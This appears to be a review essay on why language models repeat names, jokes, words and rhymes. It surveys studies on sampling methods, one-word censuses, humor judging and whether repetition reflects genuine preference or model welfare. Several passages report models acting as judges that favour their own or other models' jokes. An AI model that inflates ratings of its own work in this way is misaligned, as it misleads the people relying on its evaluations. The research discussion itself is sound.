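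Suppose the model proposes only three sets, with stated probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The first contains Elara and scores 0.2, the second contains only fresh names and scores 0, and the third scores 0.05. With $\lambda$ at 10, the program picks them 14%, 61% and 25% of the time. A strict version of the rule considers only sets in which every name scores below 0.02, and takes the one with the highest stated probability. If no set qualifies, it takes the set with the lowest score.

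The table compares this method with the others. The reviewer in the fifth row is a model that checks each name against a running count and triggers a rewrite if the name has come up too often.

| Method | Change in collision probability, in percentage points | Most common name's share | Real names in English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 20.9% | 52.2% |
| Instruction to avoid clichés | +1.1 | 22.8% | 45.6% |
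| Ban on 20 names | −5.1 | 7.9% | 20.2% |
| Names added after the story | −4.3 | 10.2% | 39.1% |
| Reviewer with a running count | −6.0 | 5.0% | 37.7% |
| Five sets, no penalty | −6.2 | 4.6% | 42.7% |
| Five sets, λ = 10 | −6.5 | 3.4% | 44.0% |
| Five sets, strict rule | −6.7 | 2.6% | 43.7% |

With Llama again excluded, the strict rule lowered the average collision probability from 7.3% to 0.4%. Little of this drop came from penalizing names for past use. Without that penalty, adding the names after the story lowered the probability by 4.3 percentage points, and asking for five sets of names brought the reduction to 6.2 points. The same models produce a much wider range of names when naming is a separate task, as we would expect if training had narrowed their answers to "write a story" without removing the other names.

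The favourites persist even without the penalty. Elara made up about a third of Qwen 3.5 9B's named characters in its ordinary stories. When the model proposed five sets and the program applied no penalty, Elara's share fell to between 9% and 12%, but it stayed the most common name throughout a run of 209 stories. This looks like a mild general preference for the name that becomes much stronger when the model is asked for a story.

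Mozo Quesada and colleagues acknowledge that part of the reduction is built in, because the rule rejects names that already appear in a large share of past stories. The 0.4% figure also understates repetition because it counts Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. About 40% of the names chosen by this method include a surname, compared with 3% to 5% in the ordinary stories. Counting only first names gives 1.0%, barely better than the reviewer's 1.1%. Gemini's three most common names under the strict rule were Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane. Gemma's most common name, when it was given the pictograms as an image, was Elias Thorne.

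The replacement names here resemble the old favourites more than those produced by the ban do. Elowen, Elian and Kaelen sound like Elara and Elias, while the ban's Hemlock and Zog don't. This is some evidence of a preference for a certain kind of name, but the resemblance could equally arise because similar names tend to appear in the same kinds of story, so a model that gives one of them a high probability will give the others one too.

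More varied names are an improvement only if they suit the stories equally well. Three readers, including the paper's first author, compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. Twelve pairs compared the strict method with ordinary stories. The majority found the strict method's names more natural in six of these pairs and the ordinary names more natural in two, with four ties. On creativity, the ordinary stories won seven of the ten pairs that weren't tied. Neither result is distinguishable from chance. The test found no evidence that the strict method's names are worse, but it is too small to show that they are equally good.

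Changing the names also barely changes the plots. With $\lambda$ at 10, the average similarity between stories fell by only 0.013. The researchers didn't try the method on prompts without pictograms, which produced the most similar stories.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The step in which the model proposes five sets comes from verbalized sampling, a prompting method from Zhang and colleagues. A user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. In the paper's example, five ordinary requests all produce the same joke, about coffee that got mugged. A single request for five jokes produces jokes about a latte in therapy and a sad coffee called "depresso", along with three others.

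Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the most probable answer to each request. When the request is for one joke, that answer is a particular joke, but when it is for a list of five, the answer contains several different ones. They argue that asking for probabilities increases variety further, because a good answer must then approximate the range of jokes that the base model learned.

The tests used 100 joke topics from a Reddit forum and 100 openings each of stories and poems, with models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Each prompt received 30 answers, generated either one at a time or in six lists of five. The variety score is one minus the average similarity of the answers' embeddings, as a percentage. In a separate test, people rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

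| Measure | One at a time | Plain list of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes, variety score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Stories, variety score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Poems, variety score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |

For jokes, asking for a list produces nearly all of the gain in variety, and asking for a probability with each answer adds little. For stories, people noticed almost no gain from a plain list and a modest one from a list with probabilities. Users can also ask for answers with a stated probability below a threshold. Lowering that threshold made Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers more varied.

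These scores don't show how many different jokes a model tells. If a model returned the same five jokes in all six lists, 83% of the pairs among its 30 answers would still be two different jokes, and its variety score would be high. Finding out whether the lists draw on five jokes or five hundred would take a count of distinct jokes, like the one from 2023.

The stated probabilities also can't be the model's chances of telling each joke when asked for one. In the coffee example, the model tells the mugging joke every time it is asked for one joke, but leaves it off the list. The numbers are part of the text the model writes, and they may reflect how common such jokes are in general.

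Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found no advantage in asking models to give probabilities with their answers. They used a set of open-ended requests, including one for a funny joke, and scored models on the total quality of their distinct answers. With 50 answers per request, GPT-4o scored 11.0% of the maximum when asked only for as many answers as possible, and 8.7% when also asked for probabilities. The score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 10.0% to 9.2%.

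The plain lists also lowered quality. Averaged over 18 open models, 50 separate requests gave 13.7 distinct answers and lists gave 27.8, but average quality, as scored by a reward model, fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10. On another set of requests, answers in lists were about a third as long, and the later ones on each list tended to be worse. Some of the variety that returns therefore consists of answers worse than the usual one. Zhang and colleagues also found that the basic form of their method lowered quality somewhat, though less for larger models.

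Jang and colleagues show the same gap between single answers and descriptions of a whole range. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 conversations. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200, so it was choosing the more likely answer in the instruction rather than favoring A. When they asked for 20 answers in one list, the proportions were nearly right.

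The instruction contained the percentages, so describing them correctly took little knowledge. A better test used 100 questions from US opinion surveys. GPT-4o either answered each question as 100 simulated people, one per conversation, or estimated the distribution of answers directly. The error was half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and actual shares, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The error was 0.46 for the simulated people and 0.22 for the direct estimate. The model evidently has information about how people's opinions vary that its single answers don't express.

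A model's ability to give varied answers on request therefore suggests that the alternatives survived training and that the distribution for single answers has narrowed. The model may still prefer its usual answer. A comedian with one favourite joke about coffee could also list five when asked, including some they would never choose to tell, and could estimate how popular each one is.

### Drawing more samples at a higher temperature

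Raising the temperature, unlike asking for a list, flattens the probabilities without changing the prompt, but Jang and colleagues' measurements show why this often fails. When GPT-4o was instructed to answer A 70% of the time, its logit for A was 14.75 higher than its logit for B. Getting a ratio of 70 to 30 would require a temperature of about 17 (14.75 divided by the natural logarithm of 70/30), but OpenAI's software allows at most 2.

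Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, examined which other tokens a higher temperature lets through. They stopped Qwen3.5-35B partway through a story and tested tokens from its ranking of possible next tokens, down to about the 80,000th. The model used greedy decoding to continue from each tested token, and a judge model assessed whether the result made sense. Tokens that led to sensible continuations were scattered far down the ranking, mixed with tokens that did not. A cut-off near the top therefore excludes many good continuations, but lowering it admits many bad ones.

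The losses multiply over a long text. If a cut-off that keeps the text sensible removes 10% of the good continuations at each of 20 points in a story, only about 12% (0.9²⁰) of the good stories remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result for every method that keeps only the top-ranked tokens. Larger models ranked the tokens slightly better, but the problem remained.

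The same paper reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. Sending the request many more times at the usual settings would mostly produce the same answer. The model can still name other cities, but repeated sampling is an inefficient way to get them.

### A million poems

Even inefficient sampling turns up rare words if the sample is large enough. Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1,130,888 poems from 16 open-weight models for *Language Models are Lazy Poets*. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had 19 models each write a prompt for every combination, which gave 70,680 prompts. Each of the 16 models then answered essentially every prompt once.

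The word "light" appears in more than 40% of each model's poems, and in 65% of those by the smallest Ministral model. GPT-OSS 20B uses "quiet" in 66% of its poems, and the Ministral models open 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". When asked for a haiku about incarceration, an Olmo model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and a Llama model with "Cold steel walls confine".

Yet each model also rhymed thousands of different words. In rhymes at most two lines apart, the number of different words ranged from 3,794 for Qwen3 4B to 6,929 for Olmo 3.1 32B. These totals include only words in a pronouncing dictionary, so they leave out invented words such as "unrelentless", which Qwen used in 20 poems. The models used most of their rhymes rarely. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 11.9% in a collection of published poems.

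That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the human collection has only 1,442 poems. In a small sample, many rhymes appear just once, and the top 1% of pairs can't cover as much of the total. The human poems also came from the Poetry Foundation, which selects accomplished work, and had a different mix of forms and subjects.

Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are lazy, in that they have a large stock of rhymes but use little of it. "Lazy" suggests an unwillingness to make an effort, which the experiment didn't measure.

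The rare rhymes may come from differences between prompts rather than from unlikely responses to any single prompt. A poem about incarceration calls for different words from one about gardening, so a model that always wrote the same poem for a given prompt could still use thousands of rhymes across prompts. Separating the two sources of variety would require sending one prompt many thousands of times. Still, the poems show that the models can produce a wide range of rhymes without being told to be original, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training erased the alternatives.

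The common words are stronger evidence for a taste than the rare ones are against it. "Light" is a weak example, because human poets like it too and the paper doesn't report how often they use it. "Plea" is a stronger one, appearing in 26% to 53% of the poems by the three Gemma models but in no more than 2% of those by any other model. If each prompt only had its own separate set of likely words, the same unusual word would be unlikely to appear in so many poems on unrelated subjects, so Gemma must have a general tendency to write "plea" in poems. That doesn't establish that Gemma prefers poems containing the word, because training could have raised its probability everywhere without creating such a preference, as apparently happened with OpenAI's goblins.

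## Do models prefer what they repeat?

A model that keeps writing "plea" in its own poems might not prefer poems with that word when it judges someone else's. Finding out requires tests in which models choose or judge. In the simplest tests, the model gives a single word, so it doesn't have to compose anything.

### One-word answers from 105 models

For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh sent 105 models 96 requests of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model received nearly every request eight times, each time in a new conversation, which produced 78,348 usable answers. A program could match the answers exactly, so the counts don't depend on embeddings or on another model's judgement.

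Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. For the most open request, "Pick a word", 372 of the 816 answers (46%) were "serendipity". "Apple" was second with 44, and the models used only 122 different words. The 87 models from major developers chose "serendipity" slightly more often (49%), so small models weren't responsible for this.

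As with "carrot" and "potato", the most common word in ordinary text is seldom the favourite answer, and "serendipity" ranks only 113th in frequency among those 122 words. Frequency has some influence on the other answers (an average correlation of 0.30 within categories) but almost no relation to how dominant the favourite is (0.08). Something else determines the favourite, possibly a taste or the model's learned estimate of which word usually follows such a request.

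When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly give the same alternative. Tesla makes up 95% of the inventors named other than Edison, mustard 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and mango 77% of the fruits other than apple. In an earlier round with 44 models, even a request for an unusual fruit produced durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%.

Parikh compared 20 categories with a survey from around 2004, in which American undergraduates listed members of each category. He used the first item each person listed.

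| Category | Answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Oak | 95% | 31% |
| Fruit | Orange | 0.4% | 14% |
| Vegetable | Tomato | 0.2% | 11% |
| Occupation | Doctor | 32% | 33% |
| Country | United States | 0.2% | 66% |

The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of the students'. The procedures differed, since the students wrote lists and the models gave one word. Pooling eight answers from each model also mixes variation within models with variation between them. When Parikh gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with full human data, the models' answers were as varied as an even choice among 2.2 options, compared with 8.9 for the students.

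A student whose list starts with "apple" thought of apples first but may like mangoes better. Similarly, a model that answers "oak" may not prefer oaks to other trees.

### Stable defaults and random spread

Some models do give unusual answers. Parikh scored each answer $a$ by how surprising it is, given what all the other models answered:

$$s(a)=-\log_2\frac{n_a+1}{N+V}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of times other models gave that answer, $N$ is the total number of answers they gave in the category, and $V$ is the number of different answers. An answer that makes up half of the others' output scores about 1 bit, and one that makes up 1% scores about 6.6. The models' averages range from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft.

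A high average can mean that a model has its own stable favourites, or only that it samples unlikely answers more often. To distinguish these, Parikh repeated the census with a requested temperature of 0, which should leave only each model's most probable answers. WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score of any model. Its unusual answers had come from random sampling, and its default answers were conventional.

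Claude Fable 5 behaved differently. At the ordinary setting, it named gouda all eight times it was asked for a cheese and mango all eight times it was asked for a fruit. The greedy check couldn't test this because every Claude model was among the 47 that ignored the temperature setting. Parikh therefore also scored each model on only its most frequent answer in each category. Fable 5 still scored 1.81 bits, compared with 1.08 for Claude Sonnet 5, a model of the same generation.

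This is the census's best evidence for a taste that belongs to one model, but it is limited. Mango is the usual second choice across all the models, and GPT-5.6 Terra also named it eight times out of eight. The next version, Fable 5.1, scored only 1.30 bits overall, near the conventional end. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 built on the same base model had different favourites in 40 of the 96 categories. A default can evidently be stable across conversations and still change with the next round of post-training.

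### Picking the funniest card

In the party game Cards Against Humanity, a model can choose a joke without writing even one word of it. Each round has a sentence with a blank and a set of cards that could fill it, most of them rude. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, took 4,947 rounds that people had played online and asked five models to pick the funniest of the ten cards in each. Each model played every round twice, with the cards in a different order the second time.

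The models picked the same card both times in 50% (GPT-5.2) to 63% (Grok 4) of rounds, compared with 10% for random picks. Any two models agreed in 21% to 45% of rounds, but a model agreed with the human player in only 13% to 18%. Each round had only one human player, whose pick was hard to predict. Even a program trained on tens of thousands of human choices predicted just 20% of them.

The repeated picks show that the models do lean towards certain cards, because they kept picking them after the cards were reshuffled. Other picks depended on layout. DeepSeek's model favoured the third card and Grok the last. A simple statistical model could predict up to 36% of a chat model's picks from only a card's position and topics, without using the sentence with the blank.

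The topics the models preferred differ from those of the jokes they repeat, such as the ones about scarecrows and tomatoes. Four of the five models picked cards about bodily functions in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for people, and cards about sex in 29% to 38%, compared with 24%. GPT-5.2 picked cards about sex in only 15%. The prompt told the models that profanity was fine, so this doesn't prove that they prefer rude jokes in general. But it suggests that the joke a chat model tells on request is a poor guide to the one it will pick as funniest.

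### Whether models rate their own kind of joke highly

In *oogiri*, a Japanese comedy game, players answer a set-up with a funny line. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to 200 set-ups from people and three models. Japanese speakers and the same three models then rated every answer from 0 to 4. The table gives the average ratings for overall funniness.

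| Answer | People's rating | GPT-4.1's rating | Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating | Claude Sonnet 4's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes online | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Human, written for a different set-up | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| By GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| By Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
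| By Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |

Sakabe and colleagues describe a bias among models towards jokes written by models. GPT-4.1 and Claude rated the jokes of all three models (their own and Gemini's) above the most popular human ones, although people rated the models' jokes below the average human answer. Both models rated Gemini's jokes highest, above their own, and people also put Gemini first when they compared the three models. Gemini rated the other two models' jokes below even the least popular human answers. Two of the three judges therefore favoured a kind of joke that models write, which they could do without recognising their own work.

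The ratings are weak evidence of taste. Gemini gave 3.29 to lines that answered a different set-up, and the models' ratings correlated with people's at only 0.17 to 0.27. Of the qualities rated separately, novelty was the most closely correlated with funniness for the models, while for people it was how relatable the joke was. A judge that valued novelty should mark down a joke that every chatbot tells, but it can do so only if it recognises the joke as common, and it has no record of the other times the joke was told when it rates a single instance.

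Numerical ratings can also collapse to a default value. For *HumorRank* (2026), Ajayi and Mitra had Llama 3.3 70B score about 12,000 jokes on four scales, and the weighted total came to exactly 70 out of 100 in 88.5% of cases. Scores this uniform reveal little about the jokes, so Ajayi and Mitra switched to showing the model two jokes about the same news headline and asking which was funnier.

Nine models wrote the jokes, and some also served as judges. The table shows how often each judge picked its own joke over a rival's, and how often a different judge picked that model's jokes.

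| Model | Share of wins when judging itself | Share of wins with another judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT OSS 120B | about 75% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | about 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 21.1% |

Ajayi and Mitra interpreted the first two rows as self-preference and rejected both models as judges. The data don't support that conclusion for GPT-5, which picked its own joke in 35 of 40 comparisons, when its jokes would have won about 34 at the other judge's rate. Gemini's excess of 25 percentage points is harder to dismiss, though it comes from jokes about only five headlines. The pilot judges may also have had different instructions from the judge they are compared with.

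Llama is the most informative case because it judged thousands of comparisons. It ranked its own jokes eighth of nine in two sets of prompts. It also had to label what was wrong with each losing joke, and it marked about half of its own losing jokes as clichés. A model can therefore write a joke and later call it overused. However, the instructions offered "cliché" as a label. Ajayi and Mitra also kept Llama as a judge partly because it didn't favour itself, so other models may differ. Llama wasn't judging at random, since on 90 difficult pairs it agreed with three human judges about as well as they agreed with one another.

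### The same model as writer and judge of stories

The closest thing to a direct test for stories is *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026). It used seven versions of two small open models, OLMo 2 7B and Mistral 7B, from the base model to the end of post-training. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. The versions also acted as judges. Each judging prompt contained two stories followed by the unfinished sentence "The more creative response is Response", and the test compared the probabilities the judge gave to "A" and "B". This method works even for a base model that can't follow instructions.

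Post-training made the stories more predictable, but according to the paper's subtitle it "barely moves its taste, as a judge, toward predictable writing". If training had made the models write predictable stories by giving them a taste for such stories, their judging should have shifted along with their writing.

That counts against a taste acquired in post-training, but it doesn't rule out one that the base model already had, because the finding concerns how much the judging changed. Small models may also judge poorly. In a pilot, the check on the judges' competence worked with the word "better" but failed with "creative", and a judge that can't tell creative stories from dull ones has little preference for post-training to change. The measure is also general and could miss a preference for a particular detail, because two stories can be equally predictable when only one has a lighthouse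 in it.

*Style over Story* (2025) has models select from a library of 200 story constraints instead of writing, so the result doesn't depend on their writing ability. The models leaned towards constraints on style. This is a preference about stories in general, and it leaves open whether a model would choose a lighthouse if offered one as a setting.

The names that models give depend heavily on the request. *Elias & Clara*, an anonymous website, asked dozens of models to name the leads of a literary love story, and 23 answered Romeo and 19 Elizabeth. In stories the models wrote themselves, Elias appeared in about 30% and Clara in about a quarter. The comparison doesn't test the models' taste, because a famous character is the right answer to the first request but would be an odd choice for a new story.

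None of these studies directly tested whether models prefer the names they use most. An experimenter could take a thousand stories about a character called Elara, make a copy of each with the name changed to Nora, and ask several models which version is better. Since only the name would differ, any consistent choice of the Elara version would have to come from the name. If the models that use Elara most often also chose that version most often, that would be good evidence of a preference.

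### Judges that shape the training

A chat model could also repeat certain content because the reward model used to train it scores that content highly. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared these with scores from six reward models, four models prompted to act as judges, and 56 language models, using the probability each language model assigned to an answer as its score.

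All three kinds of score tracked people's average ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality, or when people disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure whether judges and reward models prefer the most common answers, though Parikh cites this result as showing that they do. Part of the decline is unavoidable, because when average ratings barely differ, much of their order is due to chance and no judge could match it closely.

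Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, and training then favours one of them. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak, even a small, arbitrary difference in score could lead the chat model to give the same answer almost every time. This repetition would come from a quirk of the reward model, which the chat model needn't share when it acts as a judge.

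### The case for a taste

The case that models prefer what they repeat is strongest under a broad definition of preference. Wang and colleagues count a stable disposition to choose as a preference. When the 20 models they tested chose between pairs of tasks, the more capable ones had stronger preferences and were less likely to choose in circles, picking A over B, B over C and C over A. By Wang and colleagues' definition, a model that names gouda eight times out of eight has a preference, just as a person who always orders the same dish does.

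Model families also differ in ways that persist across subjects. Matthews and Hamilton found "world" in up to 63% of the poems by Qwen3 models and "heart" in nearly half of those by Llama 3.1 8B. The items a model repeats most are not simply the most frequent ones in its training data, as Hamilton and Mimno found with Olmo's lighthouses.

But this definition is too broad. Grok's habit of picking the last card is also a stable disposition to choose, yet few people would say that Grok has a taste for the number ten. The definition of taste used here therefore also requires the preference to persist when the prompt is reworded and to appear in the model's judgments. Fable 5's eight gouda answers don't show either, since they all came from the same wording and none involved judging.

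*B-score* (2025) offers another way to tell a preference from a habit. An answer's score is its frequency in separate conversations minus its frequency in one long conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers. If a model gives the digit 7 in 90% of separate conversations but only 10% of turns in a long one, the score is 0.8, and the paper treats the 7 as a bias that the model can correct. An answer that is frequent in both settings scores near zero, which fits a true preference or a correct answer.

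For names, the test would need careful wording, because even a novelist who loved the name Elara wouldn't give it to 30 heroines in a row. Asking the model which name it prefers would avoid that problem, but would measure its stated preference. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that people's stated preferences often differ from their choices, and tend towards ideals and socially desirable answers. Models' stated preferences may do the same, since models learned to talk about preferences from text that people wrote.

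### The case against

Some favourites depend heavily on wording. When Parikh asked for a gemstone, 30% of the answers were diamond, but when he asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone", 88% were. "Precious stone" traditionally means only diamonds, rubies, sapphires and emeralds, but those four already made up 92% of the answers to the gemstone prompt, so the new wording mostly changed which of the four the models named. Strong favourites change less with wording. Oak's share stayed almost the same, at 95%, when the prompt no longer asked for a one-word answer.

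Models' stated preferences show the same sensitivity. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), an audit of such judgements, found large inconsistencies and warns that the answers depend on how the question is put and which model is asked.

The evidence from other languages is mixed. Gemma uses the name Tiber almost only in English, while Elara and Elias are among the most common names in all four languages tested. Mozo Quesada and colleagues interpret the recurrence of the same names across models, languages and prompts as a sign of a structural bias in how models make creative choices. A preference for those names would produce the same pattern, so the recurrence isn't enough to tell whether the cause is a preference or a structural bias.

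Another objection is that rival companies' models share many of these habits, but preferences can be shared. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 of their models had similar preferences among tasks, and people in one country may like much the same food. Agreement points to a common cause, such as similar training data, and a preference with a common cause is still a preference. The objection does undermine the idea that a favourite expresses an individual model's character, since an answer of "oak" reveals nothing about one model if a hundred others give it too.

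The most serious objection is that frequency may not track preference at all. In the earlier example of a model that gives its hero one name half the time, halving the temperature raises that share to 98% without changing the model itself. If frequency measured how much the model liked the name, a user could make it like the name more by lowering the temperature. Written reasoning also affects frequency. Among 25 models that can work with or without it, 22 gave more conventional answers in the census with reasoning on, and their average score fell from 2.10 bits to 1.54.

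Most of the evidence from studies of judging suggests that models don't prefer the jokes they repeat. Llama rates its own jokes lower because it considers them clichés, and models playing a card game choose a very different kind of humour from the puns they tell. It is still unclear whether models prefer the names and lighthouses that recur in their stories, because the studies of judging didn't vary them.

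### Goals and welfare

The difference between a goal and a narrowed output distribution matters most to people who want to draw broader conclusions from a model's habits, because knowing a model's goal helps predict what it will do in situations nobody has yet observed. If a model wanted to write about lighthouses, it should steer a story set in a desert towards the coast, choose a lighthouse commission over an equally easy one, and favour the lighthouse entry when it judges a contest. If its distribution has merely narrowed, we can predict only that similar requests will produce similar stories. People who confuse the two will infer goals from habits, and may also take a model's varied output as a sign that it has no goals.

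The same mistake could distort judgements about welfare. Some theories hold that a being's life goes better when its preferences are satisfied. If models can have welfare and really prefer the name Elara, banning it frustrates that preference in a small way, but the ban frustrates nothing if Elara is merely the most probable word at that point in a story. Counting occurrences can't distinguish these cases, and it would rank a preference for the number 42 above almost anything a model chooses less regularly but more deliberately.

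Choices with consequences are better evidence of preference. Wang and colleagues' models had to perform the tasks they picked, so their choices had a consequence that naming a cheese doesn't have. An experimenter could test this with stories by offering a model two commissions, one that allows any name and one that forbids its favourite, and then making the first steadily longer and more tedious. The point at which the model switched would show how strongly it preferred the name. A model with no preference for it should switch as soon as the first commission became any worse than the second.
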